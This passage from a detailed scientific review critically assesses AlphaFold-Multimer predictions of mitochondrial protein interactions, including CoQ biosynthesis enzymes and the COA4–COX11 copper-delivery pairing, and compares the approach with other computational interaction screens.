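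So a brief contact is plausible. Whether AFM has identified the right partners is another matter, because the experiments point more clearly to Coq3. It is the one other Coq protein that tagged Coq8 recovered, and it is not paired with Coq8 in any of the eight predictions that the paper names. Nicoll and colleagues also found that COQ8B attached phosphate groups to COQ3 and not to COQ6, which would require COQ8B to touch COQ3 at least for a moment. (Guerra and Pagliarini note that the other human version, COQ8A, showed no such activity towards other proteins.)

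COQ8 boosts the reaction that COQ6 carries out, but it seems to do so by acting on COQ3, which then helps COQ6. In the experiment, COQ8B and ATP did not speed up COQ6 on their own. The rate roughly doubled only when COQ3 was also present, and COQ3 that had previously been incubated with COQ8B and ATP had a similar effect. This supports a link between COQ3 and COQ6, AFM's second-highest prediction. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that the predicted contact between COQ6 and COQ8 may help explain the boost, but the experiment gives that contact little support.

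If a successful co-IP supports a prediction and a failed one is attributed to a contact too brief to catch, no co-IP result could count against AFM. Cross-linking should also have made brief contacts easier to catch, and it did catch Coq3. A better test for Coq8 would measure its binding to purified Coq3, Coq6 and Coq7 separately, with ATP and a CoQ intermediate present.

The evidence that Coq10 and Coq6 interact is even weaker. Coq10 binds CoQ, and yeast needs it to make and use CoQ efficiently, but biologists do not know exactly what it does. Contact with Coq6 would suggest that Coq10 acts near the start of the ring modifications. Tagging Coq10 and repeating the co-IP would be an easy next experiment.

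### How fixed the arrangement is

Complex Q may not have one fixed shape, which would make a map of its contacts less informative. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, Wang and colleagues simulated the enzymes as spheres with sticky patches drifting in a box. As the researchers increased the stickiness, the spheres stayed scattered up to a threshold and then rapidly formed clusters. Harvard University's *How your cells make a molecule you can buy as a supplement* (2026) describes the accompanying experiments, in which collaborators purified the core enzymes and measured how strongly different pairs bind. Most pairs bound with medium strength, which encourages clustering but still lets the proteins separate. A few bound more tightly and probably start the clusters.

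The collaborators also attached polymer chains to chosen proteins, which blocked binding but left the enzymes active. Keeping even one enzyme out of the cluster reduced CoQ output. When Wang and colleagues shuffled which enzymes stick to which, they concluded that efficient transfer depends on the enzymes being close together, not on their particular arrangement. The natural binding pattern still seems to matter for getting all the enzymes into one cluster, since random patterns did this less reliably.

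Swaminathan and colleagues accept this view. They write that complex Q is probably a "statistical complex", which takes many shapes but depends on a few robust contacts, and they propose that AFM predicted some of these contacts. The idea is reasonable, but the ipTM does not measure how tightly two proteins bind, so a high score alone cannot identify a robust contact. The obvious check is to compare AFM's scores, pair by pair, with the binding strengths that Wang and colleagues' collaborators measured. Swaminathan and colleagues mention agreement only for Coq3 and Coq6.

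A loose cluster also makes it harder to test a predicted contact by its effect on the cell. A mutation that breaks a real contact between Coq3 and Coq5 might barely change the amount of CoQ a cell makes, because other contacts could keep both enzymes in the cluster. Researchers would have to measure directly how the two proteins bind.

At one point, the paper's discussion describes the direct interactions in the metabolon as "defined", which is too strong. Elsewhere the paper uses "nominate", which is right for all but the contact between COQ7 and COQ9, which the human structure demonstrates. Of the rest, Coq3 with Coq6 is the best supported, because other researchers reported it independently. For Coq3 with Coq5, Coq4 with Coq7, and Coq5 with Coq9, the co-IP shows that the proteins belong to the same cluster, but only AFM predicts that they touch. For the proposed partners of Coq8 and Coq10,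 the co-IP doesn't show even shared membership of the cluster.

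## Testing a prediction: COA4 and the delivery of copper

Gohil's laboratory also tested a prediction in its own speciality, the delivery of copper to cytochrome *c* oxidase. AFM predicted that COA4, a small protein that helps assemble the enzyme, binds COX11, which passes copper to one of the enzyme's core subunits. Experiments in yeast and human cells support the prediction. But the laboratory had already linked the two proteins through yeast genetics in 2022, so the finding is only partly due to AFM.

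### How copper reaches the enzyme

Cytochrome *c* oxidase passes electrons to oxygen, turning it into water, and moves protons across the inner membrane to help drive ATP production. Copper is suited to passing electrons because a copper ion can take up an electron and give it away again. The enzyme holds three copper ions. Two are together in the subunit COX2, at a site called Cu_A that faces the intermembrane space. The third is in the subunit COX1, at a site called Cu_B, beside an iron-containing haem group.

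*Coordination of metal center biogenesis in human cytochrome c oxidase* (Nývltová, Dietz and colleagues, 2022) describes the electrons' route. A carrier protein brings them to Cu_A, and they then pass through a haem in COX1 to Cu_B and a second, neighbouring haem, where oxygen binds. Without its copper, the enzyme can't work, and COX1 and COX2 become unstable.

Cells need metallochaperones, proteins that bind a metal and pass it to a particular target, to deliver copper to these sites. COX17 carries copper through the intermembrane space to SCO1 and COX11, which are anchored in the inner membrane. SCO1 then passes it to COX2, and COX11 passes it to COX1. When Nývltová and colleagues gave extra copper to human cells that lacked COX11, the enzyme's activity did not improve. Several other proteins help with these copper transfers.

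| Protein | Part in copper delivery |
|---|---|
| COX17 | Carries copper to SCO1, SCO2 and COX11 |
| SCO1 | Passes copper to COX2 |
| SCO2 | Prepares the sulphur-containing amino acids in COX2 that will hold the copper |
| COX16 | Helps bring SCO1 to newly made COX2 |
| COA6 | Helps load COX2, by a disputed mechanism |
| COX11 | Passes copper to COX1 |
| COX19 | Keeps COX11 able to bind copper |
| PET191 | Stabilizes a group of empty metallochaperones until COX17 replaces it |

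Some of these roles are provisional. COA6 binds copper very tightly in the test tube, but biologists disagree about whether it carries copper in the cell or alters other proteins so that they can carry it (*What Role Does COA6 Play in Cytochrome C Oxidase Biogenesis*). The evidence on COX19 is also mixed. According to *Regulation of COX Assembly and Function by Twin CX9C Proteins*, COX19 made in bacteria had copper bound to it. But Nývltová and colleagues point out that it has no recognized copper-binding motif, and they think it holds COX11 in the right shape.

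Copper loading is less well understood for COX1 than for COX2. *Functions of Cytochrome c Oxidase Assembly Factors* notes that nobody had directly observed the intermediates in which COX1 receives its copper. Nývltová and colleagues propose that the metallochaperones gather into one large group, which loads COX2 first and COX1 second. This coordination would protect the cell, because COX1 that has haem but no copper can promote damage by hydrogen peroxide. Human cells without COX19 or PET191 were unusually sensitive to hydrogen peroxide, and the sensitivity disappeared when the researchers suppressed an enzyme that makes the haem.

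### The predicted partners

Swaminathan and colleagues ran AFM on the known members of the pathway and on four other intermembrane space proteins: COX23, CMC2, PET191 and COA4. All four are necessary for assembling the enzyme, but the laboratory considered their positions in the pathway unresolved. Like COX17 and COX19, they belong to a family of small proteins with two pairs of cysteines, amino acids that can form sulphur bridges or bind metal ions.

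AFM recovered eight of 12 known interactions, but the laboratory apparently used the same 12 to choose its cutoff, so this result is not separate evidence of accuracy. Most of the eight also scored well in yeast. The models may still be useful for steps that had no experimental structure, including several that load COX2 with copper and involve COX17, SCO1, SCO2, COA6 and COX16.

The paper names new pairings for three of the four less familiar proteins: COX23 with COX1, CMC2 with COX2, and COA4 with COX11. AFM predicted all three pairings in yeast as well. The paper names no new partner for the fourth protein, PET191, which Nývltová and colleagues had already found in stable complexes with SCO1 and other assembly factors.

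The pairing of COX23 with COX1 has some earlier support from yeast genetics. *Cox1 mutation abrogates need for Cox23 in cytochrome c oxidase biogenesis* describes yeast that could not grow normally without Cox23. The researchers put cells lacking Cox23 under conditions that required respiration and collected the rare colonies that grew. A mutation in Cox1 had removed the need for Cox23. This links the two proteins but doesn't show that they touch. Swaminathan and colleagues report no binding experiment for this pair or for CMC2 with COX2.

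The researchers pursued COA4 because COX11 is a central member of the copper-delivery pathway. In AFM's model, COA4 binds the part of COX11 that projects into the intermembrane space, where COA4 is found. This is a useful check, because a model that put COA4 on the matrix side would have been wrong, but it is easy to pass. COX11 crosses the membrane only once and its main folded region lies in the intermembrane space, so even a mistaken model would probably have put COA4 there.

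The model also leaves out copper and a second copy of COX11. Nývltová and colleagues note that bacterial COX11 must pair with another copy of itself to bind copper stably. The predicted structure therefore can't show whether COA4 binds this pair or a single COX11 that has yet to receive its copper.

### The link from yeast genetics

The laboratory's earlier evidence came from a search for genes that could compensate for a missing assembly factor. In *A yeast suppressor screen links Coa4 to the mitochondrial copper delivery pathway*, Swaminathan, Soma and colleagues (2022) gave extra copies of 17 genes, one gene at a time, to six yeast strains, each lacking one poorly understood protein of the intermembrane space. They grew the cells on glycerol and ethanol, which yeast can use only by respiring. Earlier studies had shown that extra protein from a late step in the copper pathway can sometimes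 compensate for the loss of one that acts earlier.

Apart from replacing the missing gene itself, the only combination that restored growth was extra Cox11 in yeast without Coa4. The extra Cox11 also brought respiration almost back to normal and raised the amounts of Cox1 and the assembled enzyme. Extra Coa4 did not help yeast without Cox11, which suggests that the proteins have different functions and that Coa4 acts first.

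The researchers then changed each of the three cysteines that Cox11 needs to deliver copper. None of the altered versions rescued the cells. The rescue therefore depended on Cox11's ability to handle copper, and is less likely to have been an unrelated effect of extra protein.

Yeast without Coa4 also contained about 74% of the normal amount of copper. Adding copper to the medium partly restored respiration, but adding iron, magnesium or zinc did not. BCS, a chemical that binds copper and makes it unavailable, slowed the growth of these cells at a concentration that hardly affected normal yeast. Swaminathan and colleagues proposed in 2022 that Coa4 has two related roles, helping Cox11 load copper into Cox1 and maintaining the cell's copper supply.

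Their first attempts, by co-IP and mass spectrometry, found no evidence of physical contact between the two proteins, and they concluded that the proteins probably worked in a common pathway. A rescue of this kind does not require contact. Extra cytochrome *c*, for example, can restore respiration in yeast that lack Coa4.

The 2022 work also showed that human COA4 can replace yeast Coa4, although only about 22% of their amino acids are identical. By contrast, Nývltová and colleagues found that human and yeast COX11 cannot replace each other. If Coa4 works by binding Cox11, human COA4 must be able to bind yeast Cox11, so the surfaces where the two proteins meet have probably changed little. This fits AFM's prediction of the same contact in both species.

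### Pulling COA4 and COX11 out together

For the new study, Swaminathan and colleagues used co-IP again, tagging yeast Coa4 and following the same cross-linked procedure as for the CoQ proteins. Across three independent experiments, mass spectrometry detected Cox11 among the proteins pulled down with Coa4.

This showed the physical association that the 2022 attempts had missed. The cross-linker may have made detection possible by preserving a brief contact, but the earlier paper gives no details of the failed attempts, so other changes could also explain the new result.

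Cross-linking also doesn't rule out that a third protein connects the two proteins. COX19 is an obvious candidate, since in human cells it was present with COX11 in all the complexes that Nývltová and colleagues examined. If COA4 binds COX19 and COX19 binds COX11, pulling out COA4 would still recover COX11.

The yeast experiment also recovered Ptc5, an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from proteins. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that it might control copper delivery by removing phosphate from Coa4. That is reasonable to test, but the co-IP shows only that Ptc5 was associated with Coa4 in some way.

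The laboratory next tested the human proteins. It introduced genes for tagged COA4 and tagged COX11 into 293T cells, a common human cell line, and isolated mitochondria two days later. Pulling out either protein also recovered the other. The laboratory ran each test three times. The published methods mention a cross-linker only for the yeast experiments, so the human proteins seem to have stayed together without one.

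Recovering the pair in both directions makes it less likely that one antibody or one tag produced a false result. But both tests used cells given extra copies of both genes, and two proteins present in unusually large amounts can bind when they would rarely do so at normal levels. A co-IP of the cell's own COA4 and COX11 would be more convincing.

COX11 pulled down COX1 and COX2 as well as COA4, but COA4 pulled down neither subunit. Swaminathan and colleagues note that this agrees with AFM, which predicts no direct contact between COA4 and either subunit. But co-IP also recovers indirect partners, so COA4 should have pulled down some COX1 or COX2 if it and the subunits were bound to the same COX11 molecule at the same time.

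One explanation is that COA4 leaves COX11 before COX11 reaches its targets, which would fit the 2022 evidence that Coa4 acts first. A simpler explanation is that overexpression produced much more COX11 than the available subunits could bind, in which case most of the COX11 attached to COA4 would have been free of COX1 and COX2 anyway.

Swaminathan and colleagues also treat the recovery of COX2 with COX11 as support for MitoMatch, which includes that pair. The prediction was successful, but as the paper acknowledges, Nývltová and colleagues had reported the association four years earlier. They labelled proteins that the mitochondrion had just made and found that COX11 stayed bound to new COX2 but not to new COX1. They detected COX1 with COX11 only after adding a cross-linker. Gohil's laboratory recovered both, perhaps because it used a milder detergent or because its cells made extra COX11.

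### Human cells without COA4

To test whether COA4 matters for copper delivery in human cells, which binding alone would not show, Swaminathan and colleagues disabled COA4 in human fibroblasts using CRISPR, a method for cutting a chosen gene. They grew two clones, each descended from a single cell, and confirmed that neither contained COA4. The later measurements in the main paper all come from one clone, KO-6.

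| Measurement | Independent experiments | Result without COA4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of COX11 | 3 | Much lower |
| Copper in mitochondria | 3 | Lower, with no change in other metals |
| COX1 after treatment with BCS | 3 | Fell further than in normal cells |
| Supercomplexes that contain complex IV (cytochrome *c* oxidase) | 2 | Much lower |
| Oxygen consumption | 3 | Lower |

One plausible explanation for the results is that cells without COA4 have less COX11, so less copper reaches COX1, the cells assemble less complex IV, and respiration falls. But the measurements also fit other explanations.

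Swaminathan and colleagues describe the loss of COX11 as consistent with direct binding. Many proteins become unstable without their partners, but in this pathway removing one protein often destabilizes several others. When Nývltová and colleagues removed either COX19 or PET191 from human cells, SCO1, SCO2, COA6 and COX16 all fell below a quarter of their normal levels. The drop in COX11 shows that it depends on COA4 in some way, but is weak evidence that the two bind directly.

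The yeast result went in the opposite direction. In 2022, Swaminathan and colleagues found more Cox11 in yeast without Coa4, and more Coa4 in yeast without Cox11. The activity of the genes had not changed, so the difference arose after the cell copied them into RNA. The experiments used tagged proteins made from added genes, and these proteins may have behaved differently from the natural ones. Yeast and humans may also regulate the two proteins differently. The new paper's main text does not discuss the contrast, which deserves an explanation because the laboratory relies on yeast and human evidence together.

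The copper measurement is hard to interpret because cytochrome *c* oxidase itself contains copper. Some of the copper could be missing because there is less of the enzyme. A copper shortage could also reduce the amount of enzyme, if human COA4 helps maintain the copper supply as yeast Coa4 seems to. In that case, COA4 could affect the enzyme without acting through COX11.

The experiment with BCS shows that cells without COA4 cope poorly when copper is scarce, which is stronger evidence linking COA4 to copper than a drop in respiration would be. But it has a similar limit, because a weakness anywhere in the copper supply could have the same effect.

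A fall in COX1 also does not establish that COA4 serves the copper site in COX1. COX1 and COX2 depend on each other during assembly, so the amount of either one is a poor guide to which copper site has failed. Nývltová and colleagues found that human cells without COX11 kept about 50% of their COX1 but only 15% of their COX2, even though COX11 is known to deliver copper to COX1.

The loss of complex IV and the lower respiration show that COA4 matters to the cell, but almost any serious fault in assembling the enzyme would be expected to cause both. The two declines can also differ in size. In Nývltová and colleagues' cells without COX11, about 15% of normal complex IV activity supported 60% of normal respiration.

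Using one clone adds another uncertainty, because a clone can carry an accidental mutation unrelated to the intended one. The three repeats would not reveal such a mutation, because they would all have used cells that carried it. Gohil's laboratory had met this problem in yeast. Its first strain without Coa4 grew poorly at 37°C, and restoring Coa4 did not help. The researchers suspected that deleting the gene had damaged a neighbouring one, so they built a new strain, in which restoring Coa4 corrected the defect.

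However, an accidental mutation is unlikely to explain all the human results. Yeast without Coa4 has the same shortage of copper, sensitivity to BCS and loss of the assembled enzyme, and adding either yeast or human COA4 restores its growth. A second human clone would be most useful for measuring the amount of COX11, because the yeast and human results differ on it.

### How much AFM contributed

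The paper describes human COA4 as "uncharacterized" and credits AFM's prediction with guiding the experiments that placed it in the pathway. "Uncharacterized" is too strong, because by 2022 the same laboratory had linked yeast Coa4 to Cox11 and to copper, suggested that Coa4 acts before Cox11, and shown that human COA4 can replace the yeast protein. COA4 is also not one of the 101 proteins without a pathway in MitoCarta3.0.

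The laboratory could have reached much of the human result without AFM. *The Role of COA6 in the Mitochondrial Copper Delivery Pathway* describes how it had already placed COA6 in the pathway using more traditional methods. Extra copper rescued yeast lacking Coa6, a genetic test linked Coa6 to Sco2, and co-IP recovered Coa6 with Sco1, Sco2 and Cox2. The 2022 work on Coa4 had gone similarly until the co-IP failed.

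The human pair may not have been new either. *COX11*, a web page from the reagent supplier MedChemExpress, lists an interaction between COX11 and COA4 and attributes it to Huttlin, Bruckner and colleagues (2021), *Dual proteome-scale networks reveal cell-specific remodeling of the human interactome*. That survey, which used 10,128 human proteins as baits, produced version 3.0 of the BioPlex database. If the listing is correct, the survey had already recovered the two human proteins together, though it would not have shown that they touch.

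Unlike the genetics, AFM could predict direct contact and where it might occur. It also picked out COX11 without information from the yeast screen, so the two lines of evidence support each other.

At the rates in the copper test, a passing score multiplies the odds that two proteins really interact by about 540 (0.67 divided by 1/805). At the false positive rate of roughly 5% implied by Schmid and Walter's tests, it would multiply them by only about 13. To estimate roughly how much earlier genetic evidence helps, the table applies both figures to a pair with such evidence and to a pair about which nothing is known. The starting odds are assumptions, and none of these estimates comes from the paper.

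| Starting odds that the pair is real | Chance after a passing score, with one false positive in 805 | Chance after a passing score, with 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 (a typical pair in the screen) | 73% | 6% |
| 1 to 4 (a pair with a genetic link) | 99% | 77% |

The genetic link would make the predicted interaction between COA4 and COX11 likely even if AFM made far more errors than the laboratory estimated, which isn't true of a prediction with no earlier evidence behind it. The successful co-IP therefore provides little evidence about how often AFM is right about the map's previously unreported pairs, because the laboratory chose a pair that it already had good reason to think interacted.

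The experiments in the main text also don't test AFM's most specific prediction, because none of them changes the amino acids where the model places COA4 in contact with COX11. If changing them stopped COA4 from binding COX11 and from restoring respiration in yeast without Coa4, and COA4 still folded correctly, AFM would have located a contact that copper delivery depends on, which the yeast screen could not do.

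## Other computational searches for human protein interactions

Pei, Zhang and Cong searched for interactions among human mitochondrial proteins by computer before Gohil's laboratory did. In *Human mitochondrial protein complexes revealed by large-scale coevolution analysis* (2021), they screened 605,099 pairs of 1,118 proteins, also from MitoCarta3.0, and made 136 confident predictions, compared with 2,895 in MitoMatch.

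Swaminathan and colleagues do not cite this screen. They write that nobody had systematically evaluated AFM for large-scale searches, which is narrowly true because Pei and colleagues used the single-protein version of AlphaFold. Still, the omission makes MitoMatch look more novel than it is.

### The 2021 screen of mitochondrial proteins

Pei and colleagues estimated that running AlphaFold on every pair would take about 100,000 GPU hours, which was more than they had available. They therefore began with a fast, simplified version of RoseTTAFold, a structure-prediction network from the University of Washington. This version estimates which residues of two proteins touch, without building a three-dimensional model. They ranked the pairs mainly by their most confident contact, chose 401 candidates and ran AlphaFold only on those. For 136 of them, AlphaFold gave at least one contact a probability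 above 0.5.

Of the 136 pairs, 118 had an experimental structure or at least three reports in BioGRID, so precision was at least 87%. Recall was only 7.5%, because the researchers had counted 1,563 well-supported interactions among the same proteins. To test AlphaFold without the RoseTTAFold filter, they ran it on 473 pairs with at least three BioGRID reports, and it predicted contact for 120 (25%).

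That 25% is far below the 67% that AFM achieved on the 12 copper contacts. It is probably too low an estimate for MitoMatch, because AFM handles complexes better than the AlphaFold version used in the 2021 screen, and because some of the 473 pairs may belong to the same complex without touching. But 473 pairs from all over the mitochondrion are a broader test than 12 from one pathway.

Pei and colleagues also corrected two kinds of error that could affect MitoMatch. Thirteen proteins each had eight or more partners with a contact probability above 0.9, and for 12 of them, experiments did not support most of the partners. The researchers lowered the scores of pairs that included such proteins. They also found apparent contacts between targeting signals, which the mitochondrion cuts off after import. Ignoring the signals raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.113 to 0.132.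 The published methods for MitoMatch describe neither correction, so its predictions are suspect when they give an uncharacterized protein many partners in unrelated pathways.

Modelling only two proteins at a time can cause a different error, in which AlphaFold predicts contact between two members of a complex because the protein that separates them is missing. For example, it placed COX2 directly against COX3, but in the real enzyme COX1 separates their membrane-spanning parts. When the researchers modelled all three proteins together, AlphaFold arranged them correctly.

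The 2021 screen had already modeled some of the pairs that MitoMatch showcases, including COQ3 with COQ6, COX16 with SCO1, and COQ7 with COQ9. Pei and colleagues posted the COQ7-COQ9 model more than a year before the PDB released the experimental structure, so it was a real prediction. The model placed the contact on a patch of COQ9 where earlier experiments had found that mutations stop COQ7 from binding.

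### Adding biological evidence to AFM's output

*In silico protein interaction screening uncovers DONSON’s role in replication initiation* (Lim, Tamayo-Orrego and colleagues, 2023) reported the DONSON screen, which worked on about 70 candidates but not on the whole human proteome. Schmid and Walter developed SPOC (structure prediction and omics-informed classifier) to solve this problem.

SPOC is a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and lets each vote on whether a pair is real. The votes give a score from 0 to 1. Some of its inputs come from AFM's models, such as the predicted errors, the agreement between models and the number of hydrogen bonds at the interface. Others come from biology:

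- whether cells tend to make the two proteins at the same times
- whether cancer cells that need one of the genes also tend to need the other
- whether the proteins probably occupy the same part of the cell
- how many high-throughput experiments have already linked them

Schmid and Walter trained SPOC mainly on real pairs from cross-linking experiments, because the PDB overrepresents complexes that are easy to solve. They kept only pairs for which at least one AFM model agreed with the cross-link. An early version, whose false pairs all came from reshuffling the cross-linked proteins, gave high scores to many other random pairs. Adding ordinary random pairs to the false pairs reduced these errors.

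In a test with 128 false pairs for each real one, SPOC found 50% of the real pairs at an FDR of 5%. A version that used only AFM's models, without biological data, found 43%, and pDockQ2, the best of the existing scores, found 11%. These percentages exclude real pairs for which AFM predicted no contact. Schmid and Walter estimate that including them would lower SPOC's recall to about 20%. SPOC also ranked DONSON's known partners within the top six of more than 20,000 proteins, but the version without biological data did not.

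SPOC's weakness is that it favours pairs that biologists have already connected. Its most influential input was the number of supporting experiments in BioGRID, which accounted for 21% of its performance by one measure, and a new pair has none. The version that uses only AFM's models avoids this problem and keeps most of the recall, at least in the test with 128 false pairs.

Schmid and Walter then ran AFM on 40,459 pairs of proteins that copy and repair DNA. Of these, 1,151 passed SPOC, and 303 passed at a stricter cutoff that had let through no false pairs in testing. Their website, Predictomes, also lets users score their own AFM models, so a biologist could independently check a MitoMatch pair without running a new screen.

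### Deeper alignments and a network that learned from false pairs

Cong's group, which ran the 2021 mitochondrial screen, later searched for interactions among almost all human proteins. In *Predicting protein-protein interactions in the human proteome*, Zhang, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) improved both the alignments and the network that processes them.

Standard protein databases miss most of the animal sequences that could reveal coevolution. Only 20% of the eukaryotic genomes in the main US archive come with a list of their proteins, and much of the archive consists of short, unassembled DNA fragments. Zhang and colleagues used 30 petabytes of this material to extract protein sequences from 21,414 species, compared with 3,082 in the standard database UniRef100. Their alignments were about seven times deeper, and they helped every program tested to distinguish real pairs from random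 ones.

The network, RF2-PPI, derives from RoseTTAFold. Unlike AFM, it trained on non-interacting pairs as well as interacting ones, so it could learn that most proteins do not bind each other. After the researchers removed relatives of human proteins, the PDB had only 13,231 distinct groups of complexes, too few for training. They found more examples within single proteins, many of which consist of several compact units, called domains, that touch each other much as separate proteins do. AlphaFold's predicted structures supplied 223,441 groups of touching domains, about 17 times as many.

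RF2-PPI runs about 20 times faster than AlphaFold 2, so the researchers used it to choose which protein pairs to analyze with the slower program. The table covers the part of the search that used no earlier evidence of interaction.

| Stage | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| All pairs of 19,528 human proteins | 191 million |
| Pairs from the same compartment, or with a protein of unknown location | 111 million |
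| After a quick statistical test for coevolution | 43.6 million |
| After RF2-PPI | 1.9 million |
| After AlphaFold 2, at an expected precision of 90% | 4,379 |

The total of 17,849 predictions is four times as large because it includes results from a second search, limited to pairs that databases had already linked physically or genetically. Pairs with earlier evidence are more likely to interact, so the researchers could accept a lower score and still expect 90% precision. Pairs without such evidence usually needed a score close to 0.99.

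Zhang and colleagues estimate that they found 8–22% of human protein interactions, depending on how many exist. If 90% of their 17,849 predictions are correct, they found about 16,000 interactions, which is 22% of a total of 74,000 or 8% of a total of 200,000.

### Where the mitochondrial screen fits

Zhang and colleagues also compared the programs with different proportions of real pairs among the candidates. AFM was much worse than RF2-PPI at telling real pairs from random ones when one pair in 1,000 was real, but it beat AlphaFold 2 and the other methods when one in 10 was. This is probably because AFM was not trained on non-binding pairs, which does little harm when many of the candidates are real.

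The mitochondrial screen falls between these cases. The earlier estimate of about 3,200 real interactions among the 630,003 pairs gives a base rate of roughly one in 200, but it assumes that AFM finds 67% of them. If AFM finds only 25%, as AlphaFold did in the 2021 test, the same 2,115 or so correct predictions would imply about 8,300 real interactions, or one pair in 75. The map would then be missing more interactions, but the share of its predictions that are false would not rise.

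The laboratory's PDB test provides the closest evidence for a base rate in this range. With 100 false pairs per real one, AFM found 40% of real pairs at 90% precision. With 200 false pairs per real one, the same cutoff would give a precision of about 82%. AFM therefore seems usable for a set of proteins as small as the mitochondrial proteome, though Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason not to run the same pipeline on all human proteins.

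The table compares the four searches.

| | Pei and colleagues | Schmid and Walter | Zhang and colleagues | Swaminathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins searched | 1,118 mitochondrial | 286 that maintain DNA | 19,528 from the whole cell | 1,123 mitochondrial |
| Inputs | Alignments | AFM models and biological data | Deeper alignments, location and, for some pairs, earlier evidence | Alignments and templates for single proteins |
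| Score | Best contact probability | SPOC | Interaction probability from RF2-PPI, then AlphaFold 2 | Mean ipTM from AFM |
| Predictions | 136 | 1,151 (303 at the stricter cutoff) | 17,849 | 2,895 |
| Claimed precision | At least 87% | No errors in tests at the stricter cutoff | 90% | 85% |
| Recall | 7.5% of 1,563 supported pairs | About 20% at the stricter cutoff | 8–22% of all human interactions | 67% of 12 known pairs |
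| Share new | 13% without strong support | 5% absent from STRING | 20% absent from three databases | 57% absent from six databases |

Each search measured recall against a different set, so the recall figures do not show that MitoMatch is the most complete. A fair comparison with the 2021 screen would be to count how many of the screen's 1,563 supported interactions appear in MitoMatch.

The shares of new interactions are hard to compare too. Zhang and colleagues' second search started from pairs already in databases, which kept its share low. MitoMatch did not, but its 57% is still high for a list checked against six databases. Real discoveries and false predictions would both raise this share, and it can't show on its own how much each contributes.

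Researchers use the word "new" loosely. For example, both MitoMatch and Zhang and colleagues' list include COX2 with its assembly factor COX20. Swaminathan and colleagues count the pair among known interactions that lacked a structure, while Zhang and colleagues discuss it among previously unidentified ones. The pair is more believable because two different pipelines found it, although both rely heavily on coevolution and could share some errors. Swaminathan and colleagues do not report how many other MitoMatch pairs are on the list. Zhang and colleagues have put their predictions online, so the overlap would be easy to count. The count would be most useful for the roughly 1,650 pairs that Swaminathan and colleagues call previously unreported.

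### Is the Texas A&M method simpler and more general?

Swaminathan and colleagues argue that SPOC and Zhang and colleagues' method currently work only for human proteins, while their own method is simple and applies to any organism. It is indeed simple, since it runs AFM with nearly standard settings, averages five scores and applies one cutoff. Another laboratory could repeat it without training a network or assembling genomes. But it takes a lot of computation because AFM has to model every pair, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 on only about 1% of the pairs in their unguided search.

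The claim about other organisms is weaker. SPOC needs data that exist mainly for humans, such as which genes human cancer cells depend on, and Zhang and colleagues built their alignments around human proteins. But other parts of both methods could transfer to other organisms. The version of SPOC that uses only AFM's models needs no human data for a new pair, and an earlier network from the same line as RF2-PPI had already performed well in bacteria.

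The Texas A&M method also depends on MitoCarta3.0, an inventory of mitochondrial proteins that took years of experiments and curation. That inventory provides the method's largest gain, a roughly 20-fold rise in the base rate. An organism without a comparable list would lose that advantage unless its whole proteome were small. The laboratory also ran AFM on 11 other species, but it tested only the counterparts of human pairs that had already passed. Those tests show that the software runs on other species' proteins, but not how well it would find interactions in a new screen of one of those species.

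Swaminathan and colleagues also say that their framework makes AFM's predictions more accurate. Averaging does improve on taking the best of five models, but their main text includes no comparison with SPOC or RF2-PPI on the same pairs, so it gives no reason to think that the mean ipTM is more accurate than either.

### AlphaFold 3 and screening in pools

Newer structure models are not necessarily better at screening for interactions. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, AlphaFold 3 showed the same pattern as AFM, performing poorly when one pair in 1,000 was real and well when one in 10 was. Boltz-2, an open model from 2025, can also model protein complexes, but its main new feature estimates how tightly small molecules such as drugs bind to proteins, which does not help determine whether two proteins bind each other.

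Changing how researchers use AlphaFold 3 may matter more than changing the model. Todor, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Predicting the protein interaction landscape of a free-living bacterium with pooled-AlphaFold3*, published in January 2026, by modelling 4 to 23 proteins per job instead of two. A job with ten proteins tests 45 pairs at once, and the proteins compete for space and binding surfaces. Two proteins that would bind only because no other partner was available may separate when others are present.

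The researchers modelled all 113,050 pairs of proteins in *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome, by pooling several proteins in each of 2,027 jobs on AlphaFold 3's free website. They compared the scores with strong experimental evidence in STRING. Scores from the pools ranked a supported pair above an unsupported one 81% of the time. For a sample of 4,560 pairs modelled separately, the figure was 46%, no better than guessing. Many pairs that scored well alone scored almost zero in a pool.

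The gap may be smaller for human proteins, since the sample came from one bacterium. STRING's experimental evidence also includes proteins that share a complex without touching, so some of the apparent failures may be correct. Pooling could still be used to check MitoMatch's predictions. If each job held five predicted pairs, with about 1,000 amino acids per pair, all 2,895 pairs would fit into about 580 jobs. One person could run them in about 20 days at the website's limit of 30 free jobs a day. Pairs that scored well alone but poorly in a pool would be more doubtful.

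Todor and colleagues also measured how much protein length inflates the ipTM. For pairs that do not interact, the score in their pools was close to:

expected ipTM = 0.0044 × √(combined length) − 0.036

This gives an expected score of about 0.05 for a combined length of 400 amino acids and 0.16 for 2,000. They found a similar bias in published AFM data, although the exact numbers may differ. This bias would not raise a typical non-binding pair above MitoMatch's cutoff of 0.5, but it could explain why a long pair that scored 0.52 passed. Subtracting the expected score before ranking the pairs would require no new models.

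Pooling only about halves the computing time, so searching all human proteins is still difficult. In *Proteome-wide AlphaFold pool party*, a commentary on the bacterial study, Drew (2026) writes that screening every protein pair in an organism is still largely impractical with the computing power most laboratories have.

### Complexes in the AlphaFold Database

The AlphaFold Database, which previously held only single proteins, began adding complexes in 2026. Han and colleagues used AFM to model about 23.4 million pairs of identical proteins from 4,777 proteomes. The database released the 1.75 million models that passed the team's quality checks. A MitoMatch user can use these models to check whether a protein probably binds itself, and whether a predicted partner would bind to the same surface.

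The database is much less useful so far for pairs of different proteins. Han and colleagues modelled 7.6 million such pairs from humans and other selected organisms, but only 56,956 (0.7%) passed the same checks. They call even these "tentatively high-confidence", because pairs were more likely to pass if the two proteins had similar lengths and sequences, and so resembled a protein bound to its own copy. They are keeping these models out of the main release until they have better cutoffs.

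The other 99% are not necessarily false. To save time, Han and colleagues joined the two proteins' alignments without matching sequences by species, which removes most of the coevolution signal between them. They also took their candidates from STRING's list of physical interactions, however weak the evidence, so many may never have been direct partners. Using this list excluded pairs that nobody had linked before, so the database cannot replace a screen like MitoMatch.

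## Laboratory tests of AI-predicted interactions

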